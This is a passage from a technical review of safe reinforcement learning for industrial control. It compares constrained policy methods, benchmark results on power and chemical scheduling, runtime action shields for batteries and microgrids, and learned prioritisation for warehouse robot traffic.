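In the example, a proportional term with K_P = 2 cuts violations from 1.8 to about 1.0 a day in four rounds. They dip to 0.84 and then settle at the budget. The derivative term responds to rising violations even before they exceed the budget, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can make training unstable.

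Their analysis treats training as motion in continuous time. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost, the parameters follow the equation of a damped spring:

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

Here α and β are the strengths of the integral and proportional terms, and A depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so the proportional term acts like added friction. It leaves the resting point unchanged, because g is zero there.

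Stooke and colleagues reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. But *Saute RL* (2022) tested the PID multiplier on similar tasks and found no significant difference from an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. Damping stops the multiplier from overshooting, but it cannot correct a poor estimate of C.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

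A multiplier usually corrects the policy only after violations have risen above or fallen below the budget. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy within the budget throughout training. Their algorithm, CPO, computes a new multiplier at every update, so no accumulated penalty can overshoot.

CPO first limits how far one update can change the policy. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. The average divergence must stay below a small number δ. The policies that meet this condition form the *trust region*, in which data from the current policy can still predict the cost of the new one:

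predicted cost = C + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. E averages over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there.

This prediction is still too complicated to optimise over thousands of network weights, so CPO replaces it with a straight-line approximation, the *linearised constraint*:

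C + b·Δ ≤ d

where Δ is the change in the weights and b holds the rate at which the cost changes with each weight. Suppose a policy has only two weights, x and y. Raising either one increases the return equally, but each unit of y also adds one violation a day. The trust region allows a step of length 0.2, the budget is 1 and the current cost is 0.9. The step that most improves the return raises both weights by 0.14, which takes the predicted cost to 1.04. CPO raises y by only 0.1 and x by 0.17, for a predicted cost of exactly 1.

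Sometimes no step within the trust region can bring the cost within the budget. If the current cost is 1.3, lowering y by the full 0.2 still leaves a cost of 1.1. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows, regardless of the return. From 1.1, the next update can reach the budget and still improve the return a little. After calculating each step, CPO shortens it until the estimates from the data satisfy the original conditions.

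Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the cost after an update that solves the trust-region problem exactly:

C_new ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the excess term is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, however, no policy can have a discounted total above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With these ordinary settings, the theorem therefore rules out nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 by changing δ alone would require a δ of about five billionths, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next. The theorem explains why small steps are safer than large ones, but an engineer cannot quote it as a limit on violations.

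Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a full guarantee takes steps too small to be practical. They recommend a safety margin, which they create by adding to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

The CPO experiments used simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. An ordinary multiplier usually brought the cost to the limit eventually, but in one task with a four-legged robot the cost jumped after about 350 rounds, when the robot learned to run. Fixed penalties did worse in the same task. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never earned any reward.

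Stooke and colleagues cite later, less favourable tests of CPO in Safety Gym, in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better. Trust regions are still worth using, partly because they combine easily with a multiplier. The resulting method, TRPO-Lagrangian, adjusts λ as above but limits the size of each policy update.

### Newer methods and what they guarantee

Research in 2025 and 2026 has kept the trust region but changed other parts of the method. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's update and its predictions from the current policy's data. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, which limits the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted total. This suits plants that run all year, because a violation next month counts as much as one today. ACPO also has a worst-case bound on the violation after each update.

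Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, address two weaknesses of cost budgets: violations become too rare to learn from as the policy improves, and updates that raise the return often raise the risk as well. Their method, CCPO, first learns a risk score F between 0 and 1 for each state:

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s))·E[F(s′)]

where u(s) measures how badly the present state breaks the limits and s′ is the next state. If u is simply 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the policy is deterministic, F equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The score therefore shrinks with the time left before a violation, just as discounting shrinks later rewards, and it is zero in a state from which the policy never breaks a limit. This gives the agent a warning well before anything goes wrong.

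CCPO then calculates two directions for changing the weights, one that raises the return and one that lowers the risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Suppose the return improves in direction (1, 0) and the risk falls in direction (−1, 1). Adding the two gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on the return. Removing the opposing parts leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and every mixture of these with positive coefficients makes some progress on both. These mixtures form a *cone*, which gives the method its name. CCPO picks the mixture in which both parts have the same length, here (0.29, 0.71).

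Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step in this direction both raises the return and lowers the risk. The proof requires smooth objectives and exact directions, but real training estimates the directions from samples. Under a further assumption, the risk comes close to its minimum after a finite number of updates and stays there. But the method has no budget d and pushes the risk towards the lowest achievable level, so a manager who accepts one violation a day cannot set that as the limit.

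In a simulated braking task, CCPO avoided the obstacle from all 15 starting points, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. On four simulated robot and vehicle tasks, CCPO had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%, compared with 5% to 50% for CPO and 3% to 48% for a multiplier method based on PPO. The comparison favours CCPO, since the other two methods aim to keep an average cost within a budget rather than eliminate violations. CPO earned a higher return than CCPO on the racing-car task, 17.7 against 13.9. Hao and colleagues did not test any power system or warehouse.

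The table compares what the developers of each method have established.

| Method | Guarantee | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Convergence to the best policy within the budget, if λ changes slowly enough | The final policy |
| PID multiplier | The same resting point as an ordinary multiplier, with no proven speed | The final policy |
| CPO | Cost of at most d plus an excess term | Every update, but too loosely to be useful with ordinary settings |
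| ACPO | A worst-case violation of a long-run average budget | Every update |
| CCPO | Lower risk and higher return when the two conflict | The direction of those updates, and the level of risk only after a finite number of them |

Guarantees that cover training matter mainly when the agent learns on the plant itself. In that setting, none of these methods offers a usable limit on the number of violations.

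### SafeOR-Gym: nine industrial problems

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots, whose controls vary smoothly. Industrial agents also make on/off decisions, and their mistakes may show up only days later. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine test environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. They ran eight algorithms with the same violation budget of 25 per episode:

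- **CPO** and **TRPO-Lagrangian**.
- **FOCOPS**, a cheaper relative of CPO that needs only first-order calculations.
- **OnCRPO**, which maximises the return while the policy is within budget and minimises the cost while it is not.
- **P3O**, which adds an adjustable penalty to PPO.
- **DDPG-Lagrangian**, **SAC-Lagrangian** and **SAC-PID**, which learn from stored data that earlier policies collected.

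The table gives the results for 11 test cases, since two of the environments have two versions. Each result is an average over ten test episodes.

| Test case | Algorithms within the budget |
|---|---|
| Ordering stock in a supply chain with nine sites | All eight |
| Running and maintaining three compressors | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| The same with random breakdowns | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Scheduling five generators | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, OnCRPO, P3O |
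| The same on a network with four connection points | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, OnCRPO, P3O |
| Running batteries and generators on a small grid | All except DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-PID |
| Planning new generators and lines for five regions | CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, OnCRPO |
| Blending liquids to a required quality | None |
| Scheduling chemical production | None |
| The same with a choice of equipment for each task | None |
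| Producing liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon | None |

In the two chemical scheduling cases, costs were between 71 and 84 for every algorithm. In the liquid-gas plant, the lowest was about 11,700. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the slow learning in the scheduling cases to on/off decisions and delayed effects. A small change to an action can make a whole sequence of tasks impossible, whereas gradient-based methods assume that small changes have small effects. Ramanujam and colleagues could also solve the deterministic cases with a conventional optimisation program that enforces every constraint, so safe solutions to those cases do exist.

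Staying within the violation budget did not ensure good performance. All eight algorithms had no violations in the supply chain, but their results ranged from a profit of about 7,600 to a loss of about 14,400.

The budget also has no clear physical meaning. The environments often correct an impossible action before carrying it out, and in several of them the cost includes a penalty for the correction. A total cost of 25 may therefore combine actual constraint violations with penalties for proposed actions that never reached the simulated plant. An operator who adopts one of these environments should first split the cost into separate quantities, each with its own budget.

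### Results on power systems

Four of the 11 cases concern electricity. In the simplest, the agent decides every hour for a day which of five generators to run and at what power. The constraint cost measures violations of rules on how quickly a generator may change its output and how long it must stay on or off. TRPO-Lagrangian's operating cost was 11% above the lowest possible, with a constraint cost of 9. FOCOPS broke no rules, and its operating cost was 12% above the minimum. P3O also broke no rules, but its operating cost was 2.8 times the minimum.

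That last result shows why it matters which requirements go into the reward and which into the violation budget. In this environment, failing to supply customers lowers the reward but does not count toward the budget, so a policy can leave customers without power and still have zero violations.

The ranking changed when the generators were spread across a network with lines of limited capacity. OnCRPO and CPO came within 19% and 21% of the minimum operating cost. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the violation budget, but its cost was about twice the minimum. The best algorithm for one model of a grid may therefore not be the best for a more detailed model.

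The battery case has three generators, three batteries and a line that is switched off because of wildfire risk. Six of the eight algorithms kept the constraint cost at 0.05 or less. SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest operating cost of all, but it failed in both generator-scheduling cases, with constraint costs of 153 and 196. In the planning case, DDPG-Lagrangian spent only 19 on new equipment, compared with about 300 for the best methods. It left most of the demand unmet, which resulted in a constraint cost of 689,140.

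### Choosing an algorithm and reading its training curves

For an agent that trains in a simulator, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are sensible first choices. TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget in seven of the 11 cases and CPO in six, while the three methods that learn from stored data each met it in one or two. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that stored data may misrepresent the costs of the current policy. These methods may still be necessary when data are scarce, but they need more testing. In the cases with published timings, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO took less than five hours on one graphics processor, so an engineer can train several policies with each and compare them.

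The first sign of trouble is *oscillation*, when cost and multiplier rise and fall in turn. To reduce it, the engineer can lower η, add a proportional term, or rescale the reward and the cost so that λ need not grow very large. Smoothing the cost curve can hide the oscillation. In the two-policy example, the average over four rounds is exactly one violation a day, although no policy in the cycle has that rate. Engineers should test each saved policy separately on new episodes and install one that meets the budget by itself.

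Too little data per round can also cause oscillation. Suppose the budget is one violation in 100 days and each round simulates ten days. Even a policy that exactly meets the budget has no violations in about 90% of rounds, so λ usually drifts down and then jumps when a violation occurs. Longer rounds help, as does replacing the violation count with a measure of how close the plant came to its limit.

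Another common failure is *collapse into inaction*. In the blending case, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and three other algorithms earned almost no reward because they had learned to do very little, yet they still had constraint costs of 180 to 270. When the reward is minus the operating cost, inaction instead produces a suspiciously good reward and a huge constraint cost, as with the agent that built almost no generators. A multiplier that starts too high can cause the low-reward form of collapse. Achiam and colleagues found that a starting value of 1,000 kept their simplest robots within the limit but greatly reduced their return. A good starting policy or a gradual increase in the multiplier helps here, as it does with a large penalty in a hand-written reward. The engineer can also give unmet demand its own budget, so that doing nothing violates a constraint.

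A total cost can also hide a shift from one type of violation to another. In the liquid-gas plant, agents first produced too much and overfilled the tanks. Shortages appeared only about halfway through training, once the agents had learned to produce less. An engineer who plots each type of violation separately can see this shift and will not stop training just before it.

A policy can meet its budget on average and still fail badly in rare episodes. *Saute RL* tests a method that combines a multiplier with a CVaR constraint on a simulated car that must avoid hazards. The average cost was 1.02 per episode, and at least 90% of episodes had no cost at all. But the 99th percentile was 39, so about one episode in 100 had a cost at least that high. A training curve of average cost would show this policy well within a budget of 2.

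Engineers should plot the 90th and 99th percentiles of cost along with the mean to find such episodes. If the worst episodes are unacceptable, they can switch to an almost-sure budget and let the agent see how much of it remains. *Saute RL* uses this approach, and on the same task it had an average cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero. The agent's task score fell slightly, from 2.96 without a safety constraint to 2.81.

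## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A policy trained under a violation budget may still break a limit occasionally, which is unacceptable for a hard limit. Engineers therefore often place a shield between the agent and the plant that checks each action and replaces it if necessary. The check works for any policy, even a random one, and needs no proof about the neural network, but it does require knowledge of the plant. The simplest shields use only the permitted range of each command, while the most elaborate use a model that predicts several minutes ahead.

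### Clipping and masking

*Clipping* moves a command that lies outside its range to the nearest permitted value. *Masking* removes forbidden options from a list before the agent chooses, as the two-hour timer for chillers did. Neither method needs a model if the range is fixed.

Often the range depends on the state of the plant, and the shield then needs a formula and a sensor reading. Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026), in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, simulated a village power system with a 672 kWh battery. The battery can deliver up to 600 kW, loses 5% of the energy on discharge and should normally stay above 10% charge. With one-minute steps, the highest permitted discharge in kW is the smaller of 600 and

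60 × 0.95 × 672 × (charge − 0.10)

Suppose the charge is 12% and the agent proposes 600 kW for two minutes in a row. The formula gives 766 kW, so the shield passes the first command unchanged. That minute drains 10.5 kWh and leaves the battery at 10.43%. The formula now gives about 166 kW, so the shield cuts the second command to that value. The battery is safe, but another source has to supply the missing 434 kW if the village needs it.

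This check fails if the sensor is faulty. If the true charge is 11% when the sensor reads 12%, the battery falls below its floor, to 9.4%, in the first minute, but the readings show no violation. An engineer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by one percentage point can subtract that point from every reading. The shield then allows only 383 kW in the first minute.

Forecasts cause more trouble than sensors when a limit depends on future conditions. In *A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling*, Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues (2026) simulated a 10 MWh battery at an Italian transport hub. The battery may charge only from surplus solar power and discharge only to meet demand that the solar panels do not cover. The agent sets the battery's power for each hour before that hour's sunshine and demand are known, so the shield checks the action against forecasts.

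The researchers compared clipping with a cruder shield that replaces any unsafe action with "do nothing". The battery's command broke a rule in 5.2% of the hours of the test year with clipping and in 1.3% with replacement. The hub's annual energy bill was only 0.3% higher with replacement than with clipping. Clipping sets the command exactly at the predicted limit, so the command breaks the rule if the hour is even slightly cloudier than forecast. Replacement avoids this because an idle battery cannot break either rule. Both shields kept the battery within its charge limits, which depend on a known reading. Over 80% of the remaining violations came from charging with more power than the panels had to spare.

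### Projecting to the nearest allowed action

Clipping handles each command separately, so it fails when a rule links several commands. Suppose a house needs exactly 4.5 kW. The agent proposes 3 kW from one battery, 2 kW from another and 1 kW from the grid, but the first battery can deliver only 2 kW. Clipping the first command to 2 kW gives a total of 5 kW, which is still 0.5 kW too much.

*Projection* looks for the allowed combination closest to the proposal. With a as the proposed commands and u as the commands that the plant receives, it solves

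minimise (a₁ − u₁)² + (a₂ − u₂)² + (a₃ − u₃)²

subject to u₁ ≤ 2 and u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 4.5. The answer is 2, 1.75 and 0.75 kW. The first battery runs at its limit, and the other two sources share the remaining correction equally. Problems of this type, with a squared distance and linear constraints, are called quadratic programs, and computers solve them quickly.

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) uses projection to enforce the rule that a house with solar panels and two batteries must always be able to run for an hour if the grid connection fails. The program works backwards from the end of that hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable. For each earlier minute, it keeps only the charge levels from which some permitted command covers demand and leads to an acceptable level a minute later.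 After 60 steps it has the set of charge levels that are safe now, and the projection must keep the batteries inside that set.

Over 50 simulated days, the batteries' charge never fell below the safe level by more than the solver's rounding tolerance. The slowest calculation took 0.23 seconds, well within the one-minute step. The model behind such a shield can be simpler than the real plant, as long as it includes everything the plant can do. Here that means forecast errors must stay within known bounds. The batteries must also be large enough to last an hour, or the safe set is empty and the projection has no solution.

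An engineer can avoid the optimisation problem by replacing a rejected action with one from a fallback controller. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, tested this on a simulated site with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and stores for heat and electricity. The site could always buy electricity, so the only rule to check was that heat production stayed within 15% of demand. The fallback ran the combined unit first and then the boiler. In another version the agent had no fallback and kept proposing actions until one passed the check.

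The table gives averages over five runs, with scores relative to the trained agent without a shield. Before training, the agents acted at random.

| Shield | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| Fallback controller | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
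| Repeated proposals | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Projection produced the best trained agent but slightly exceeded the 15% limit before training. It used linear approximations of the machines, while the other two shields used more accurate models fitted to past data. Ceusters and colleagues suggest tightening the tolerance to allow for modelling errors. They used a loose tolerance themselves to limit computing time, and they left faulty sensors for future work.

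### Finding the safe states in advance

A permitted action can still make a later violation unavoidable. A shield computed, or *synthesised*, from a model rules out such actions before the plant starts running. Su and colleagues describe the two inputs to this synthesis as a safety specification and a simplified model of the system's behaviour.

Suppose a battery supplies a site while the generator is off, and each step drains one or two units of charge. Starting the generator takes one step, during which the battery still supplies the site. The program first marks the states with a charge of 0 or 1 as unsafe, because a two-unit drain would cause a blackout even if the generator started at once. It then finds the actions that might lead to a marked state. Waiting at 2 or 3 could leave a charge of 1 or less, so the shield permits only "start" there. Waiting at 4 leaves at least 2, so the agent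 may choose either action. In larger problems, the program repeats the marking until it finds no new states to mark.

The shield can look up the resulting table instantly. But the safety guarantee holds only if the model covers every possible change, so a single step that drained three units when the model allowed for fewer would break it. The table also grows quickly as more quantities are tracked, and six quantities with ten levels each already give a million combinations.

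*Control barrier functions* do a similar job for quantities that vary smoothly. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. The shield accepts an action only if the next state x′ satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The safety margin may therefore shrink by at most a share α in one step. If it starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

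For the village battery, let h be the charge above the 10% floor, in percentage points, and let α be 0.2. At 12% charge the margin is 2 points, so the charge may fall by 0.4 points in the first minute, which limits the power to 153 kW. In the second minute the limit is 123 kW. With α = 1, the margin only has to stay at or above zero, and the limits are again 600 kW and then 166 kW. A smaller α makes the battery reduce its power gradually instead of running at full power and then stopping.

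The shield needs a model that predicts x′, and any prediction error uses up part of the margin. Choosing h is harder, because a valid h must also account for demand and the state of the generators. Suppose the village needs 220 kW from the battery while a generator warms up. The rule above allows only 153 kW, so no action satisfies both requirements. Eichelbeck and colleagues chose projection partly because barrier functions are difficult to find for complex systems.

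### Simulating an action before carrying it out

A *predictive shield* tests each action the agent proposes in a model of the plant before the action is carried out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, preprint, April 2026) describes a simple version for a transmission grid. At each step, the agent can disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulates the chosen action one step ahead and replaces it with "do nothing" if any line would carry more than 98% of its rated load.

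Malik tested the shield on a small simulated grid after forced line outages, in episodes of up to 200 steps. An agent without the shield kept the grid running for 50 steps on average, with a peak line load of 121% of the rating. With the shield, the grid ran for 158 steps, but the peak load was still 114%, far above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. A likely reason is that an outage may already have overloaded a line, and the shield's replacement action, doing nothing, leaves it overloaded. The replacement action must also be safe, but the shield did not check this. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later.

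A third agent, which chose among broader switching goals and had the same kind of shield, survived all 200 steps with a peak load of 85%. But on a much larger grid, the agent without a shield also survived every step, with a peak load of 88% compared with 87% for the full system. These results are weak evidence for shielding. The preprint still contains instructions for inserting missing figures, and it gives two different accounts of how the shield replaces a rejected action.

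A stronger predictive shield uses simulation to test whether a fallback controller could still bring the plant back to safety after the proposed action. If the fallback succeeds in simulation, the action is safe to take, because the fallback will still be available at the next step. Nekoei and colleagues built their microgrid shield around this test.

### A remote microgrid with nested shields

Many remote communities have no connection to the main power grid. Nekoei and colleagues, some of them at the research institute of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, studied a system for such communities with a wind turbine, the battery described above and two fuel generators. The agent receives forecasts of wind and demand for the next 7.5 hours. Every minute it chooses the battery's power and whether to start a generator, stop one or change nothing. Its reward is the negative of the sum of fuel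 use and a weighted measure of battery wear. The equipment has many operating rules.

| Equipment | Rules |
|---|---|
| Battery | Charge between 10% and 90%, or down to 5% in an emergency; at most 600 kW in either direction |
| Each generator | A three-minute warm-up at 100 kW and a five-minute cool-down at zero |
| | At least 30 minutes of running after each start |
| | Otherwise between 120 and 400 kW, or up to 440 kW in an emergency |
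| | An average of at most 280 kW over the last 48 hours of operation |
| Both generators together | A fixed order for starting and stopping; equal loading as a share of capacity |
| Whole microgrid | Production equals demand every minute |

One shield for all these rules would be hard to design and check, so each device has its own *shielded controller unit*, which enforces only that device's rules. A higher unit coordinates the two generators, and the top unit balances the whole microgrid. Each unit contains a digital twin, a model updated with sensor readings, so a higher unit can predict how the lower ones will respond to a command.

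The top unit first tries to follow the agent's battery command, then uses wind, and covers the remaining demand with the generators. If production still does not match demand, it changes the battery command and, if necessary, draws on the emergency reserves. Surplus wind power goes unused. This order of priorities reduces the risk that the shield allows no action, because it specifies which limits the shield may relax to meet demand.

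#### The nine-minute recovery test

Balancing the current minute is not enough, because a stopped generator cannot return at once. If the agent stops one just before demand rises, the generator must finish its five-minute cool-down and a three-minute warm-up before it can deliver full power. The top unit therefore simulates the proposed start or stop command followed by eight minutes in which a fallback controller tries to start the generators. It does so under two scenarios:

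- **Worst case:** demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its historical minimum, both at the fastest rate on record. The battery discharges as much as it can, and the devices may use their emergency reserves.
- **Constant conditions:** demand and wind stay as they are, but the devices may not use their reserves.

If either simulation ends in a power shortage, the shield changes "stop" to "no change", or "no change" to "start", until it finds a command from which the system can recover. The test does not use the agent's forecasts, so a bad forecast cannot weaken it.

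Suppose the wind has dropped to zero, demand is 320 kW, both generators are off and the battery is at 12%. The battery can deliver 12.8 kWh before it reaches its normal floor. If a generator starts now, it supplies 100 kW during its three-minute warm-up and the battery supplies the other 220 kW, which uses 11 kWh. If the agent waits a minute, the battery must also supply the full 320 kW for that minute, which adds 5.3 kWh and brings the total to 16.3 kWh. The emergency reserve would cover the difference, but it can't be used in the second scenario. The shield therefore replaces "no change" with "start".

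#### Results on 100 simulated days

Nekoei and colleagues ran the study in simulation, using a year of recorded demand and wind data. They trained ten agents with soft actor-critic and tested them on the first ten days of each month from February to November. The agents broke none of the rules and used on average 24% less fuel than a heuristic that reproduces a policy in current industrial use, with similar battery wear. The heuristic always keeps at least one generator on, which burns at least 40 litres an hour at minimum power, so an agent can save fuel by switching both off when it is safe to do so.

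The researchers then removed the recovery test. A simple policy that tried to keep the generators off burned almost no fuel but often left the village short of power. Agents trained with a penalty for shortages instead of the test used more fuel than the shielded agents and still caused occasional shortages. Agents trained with a Lagrangian multiplier avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded agents. The heuristic performed about as well without the test as with it, which suggests its own rules were already cautious.

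The lack of violations shows that the shields worked as designed when their model was correct. The digital twins received the exact state of every device, so the experiment did not test sensor faults or model errors. Neither scenario includes a generator that fails to start. The training episodes also began at random times in the same year as the test days, so the agents may have trained on some of those days, which could inflate the fuel savings.

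### Training with the shield on

If the shield is active during training, the agent learns from the results of the corrected actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends training and operating with the same shield. It cites earlier work in which a policy that did not account for its shield kept proposing forbidden actions, so the system switched back and forth between the policy's choices and the corrections.

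The experiments on energy systems support this advice. In the microgrid, agents trained with the recovery test did best. At the multi-energy site, an unshielded agent needed almost two and a half years of simulated operation to match the score that the fallback shield achieved before any training. An agent learning on a real plant would control it poorly, and possibly dangerously, during those years.

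A shield also removes some information from the training data. When the village battery can deliver only 166 kW, proposals of 200 and 600 kW have the same result and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn that 600 kW is further from the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. This aliasing can slow learning because the reward does not indicate how the agent should change its proposals.

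One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes, sometimes scaled to the size of the correction. The evidence for this is mixed. In the microgrid, agents trained with such a penalty kept the generators on longer and performed worse than agents trained with the shield alone, because they stayed far from situations in which the shield might act. Ceusters et al. and Eichelbeck et al. also used penalties and obtained good results, but neither group tested the same shield without a penalty.

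Ghione and colleagues instead gave a small bonus for every step without a violation. The share of hours with a violation fell from 10.3% to 6.5% when counting only hours when the battery was active. But the share of all hours with a violation rose from 1.3% to 1.6%, because the battery was active about twice as often. The first agent looked safer on that measure partly because its battery was idle most of the time. An engineer can reasonably start without a penalty and add one only if the agent proposes so many forbidden actions that it stops learning.

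### Over-caution and hidden weaknesses

Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a perfect shield does not keep the agent from finding the best safe policy, contrary to a common objection to shields. They call a shield perfect if it blocks an action only when that action could take the plant to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. Such a shield leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every blocked action with a safe one. The shielded agent can therefore follow any safe policy, and a training algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem can also find the best safe one.

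The proof assumes that the plant starts in a safe state and that its behaviour does not change over time, but a chiller's behaviour changes as it slowly collects scale. The proof also assumes that a perfect shield exists, while real shields usually block more than they must. The worst case used for the microgrid, for example, combines the fastest recorded rise in demand with the fastest recorded fall in wind, and the two may never coincide. Even so, the shielded agents used less fuel than those trained without the recovery test, so in that study the shield's extra restrictions added less to fuel use than the caution the other agents learned from penalties.

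In the house with two batteries, the shielded agent's daily costs were 7% higher than those of an agent that was only penalized for breaking the one-hour rule. Part of that difference comes from obeying the rule, which the penalized agent sometimes broke. To find out whether a shield is too strict, an engineer can run the actions it blocked in a more detailed simulator. If most are harmless, a better model or narrower forecast bounds would give the agent more freedom.

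A shield can also hide a bad policy. At the multi-energy site, an agent that acted at random scored 94.6% with the fallback shield in place, because most of its proposed actions failed the check and the fallback controller was in effect running the site. Judged by score alone, the agent would have seemed nearly as good as a trained one. Counting the shield's interventions reveals the difference. In Malik's outage test, the ordinary agent triggered the shield about 24 times per episode, while the agent with broader switching goals triggered it once in four episodes.

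Engineers should therefore record each proposed action along with its replacement, and also test the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. When Eichelbeck and colleagues switched off the one-hour rule for an agent that had trained with it, the batteries fell up to 0.40 kWh below the safe charge, compared with up to 0.67 kWh for the agent trained with only a penalty. Training with the shield had made the first agent safer, but not safe enough to run the house without it. If the shield on a real plant fails, the fallback controller should take over from the agent.

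## Feasibility and safety limits in warehouses and supply chains

A single decision in a warehouse or supply chain combines many discrete choices, such as which robot goes first or which site receives a pallet, whereas a battery's shield has to check only a few commands at a time. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to rank 100 robots, so no program can try them all. The choices also affect one another, because robots share aisles and products share storage space. Changing one choice can make a whole plan impossible, as in SafeOR-Gym's chemical scheduling cases.

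Delays are also longer in supply chains. A chiller responds to a new setpoint within minutes or hours, but goods may arrive weeks after the order, so an agent that detects a shortage or a full warehouse may be unable to correct it for some time.

The usual harms are stock-outs and gridlock. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* notes that a firm may have to shut a warehouse for hours after a jam or a collision. Stock-outs are harder to see because, if a product sells out at noon, the sales records do not show how many people wanted it that afternoon. An agent that learns from those records will order too little again. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time the product ran out.

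### Dividing the work between an agent and a planner

Many designers let the agent set priorities, quantities or values, then have a conventional planner or solver produce a plan that obeys the rules. For example, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (2025) restricts every action to the feasible region of a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

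This agent only guides the planner's choice, whereas an agent behind a shield proposes a complete action. A badly trained agent may lead to a slow or expensive plan, but the plan still obeys every rule in the planner. The guarantee covers only those rules, and it holds only if the planner finds a plan in time.

### Robot traffic in a simulated warehouse

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, tested this design on simulated fleets of 80 to 120 robots. The robots move one grid cell per time step and get a new destination whenever they reach their current one. Two of the researchers work for Symbotic, a warehouse-automation company that helped fund the study.

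The network receives the shortest path from each robot to its next destinations and outputs a ranking of all the robots. The planner does the rest:

1. It finds a path for the top-ranked robot as if it were alone.
2. It plans for the others in order of rank, treating the paths it has already planned as moving obstacles.
3. If a robot has no free path, the planner provisionally assigns its shortest path, even if other robots are in the way.
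4. A repair step checks the next 20 time steps and makes robots wait wherever two would collide.
5. The robots carry out the first five time steps, and the cycle starts again.

In most tests, the network supplied five rankings per cycle. The planner tried all five, added a large penalty for each robot without a free path, and kept the ranking with the shortest paths after penalties.

Zheng and colleagues trained the network with PPO on this reward:

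reward = −(average distance to the robots' destinations) − 1,000 × (share of robots that are stalled) − 1,000 × (share of robots without a free path)

The reward has no term for collisions because the repair step prevents them whatever the ranking. In temporal logic terms, the planner guarantees a safety property (no collisions) but not a liveness property (every robot eventually arrives). If four robots stand in a loop and each needs the next one's cell, all four may wait forever without colliding. Zheng and colleagues report that such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

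The repair step was often needed. On the more crowded of two maps, which resembles a Symbotic warehouse, some of the 120 robots had no free path in 97% of cycles with learned rankings and 99% with random ones. With 80 robots, the figures were 34% and 83%. Learned rankings reduced the need for repairs, but at high density the system still relied mainly on the repair step to avoid collisions.

#### The 25% gain in throughput

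On average, the robots completed 25% more tasks with learned rankings than with random rankings in the same planner. The gain ranged from 3% to 80% and was largest on the crowded map with 120 robots and one ranking per cycle. MIT also describes the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms, but the paper's results show a smaller lead over the best of these. The learned system completed 7% to 13% more tasks than a conventional planner that won a 2023 robotics competition. With 80 robots on the crowded map, another conventional planner beat the learned system by 13%.

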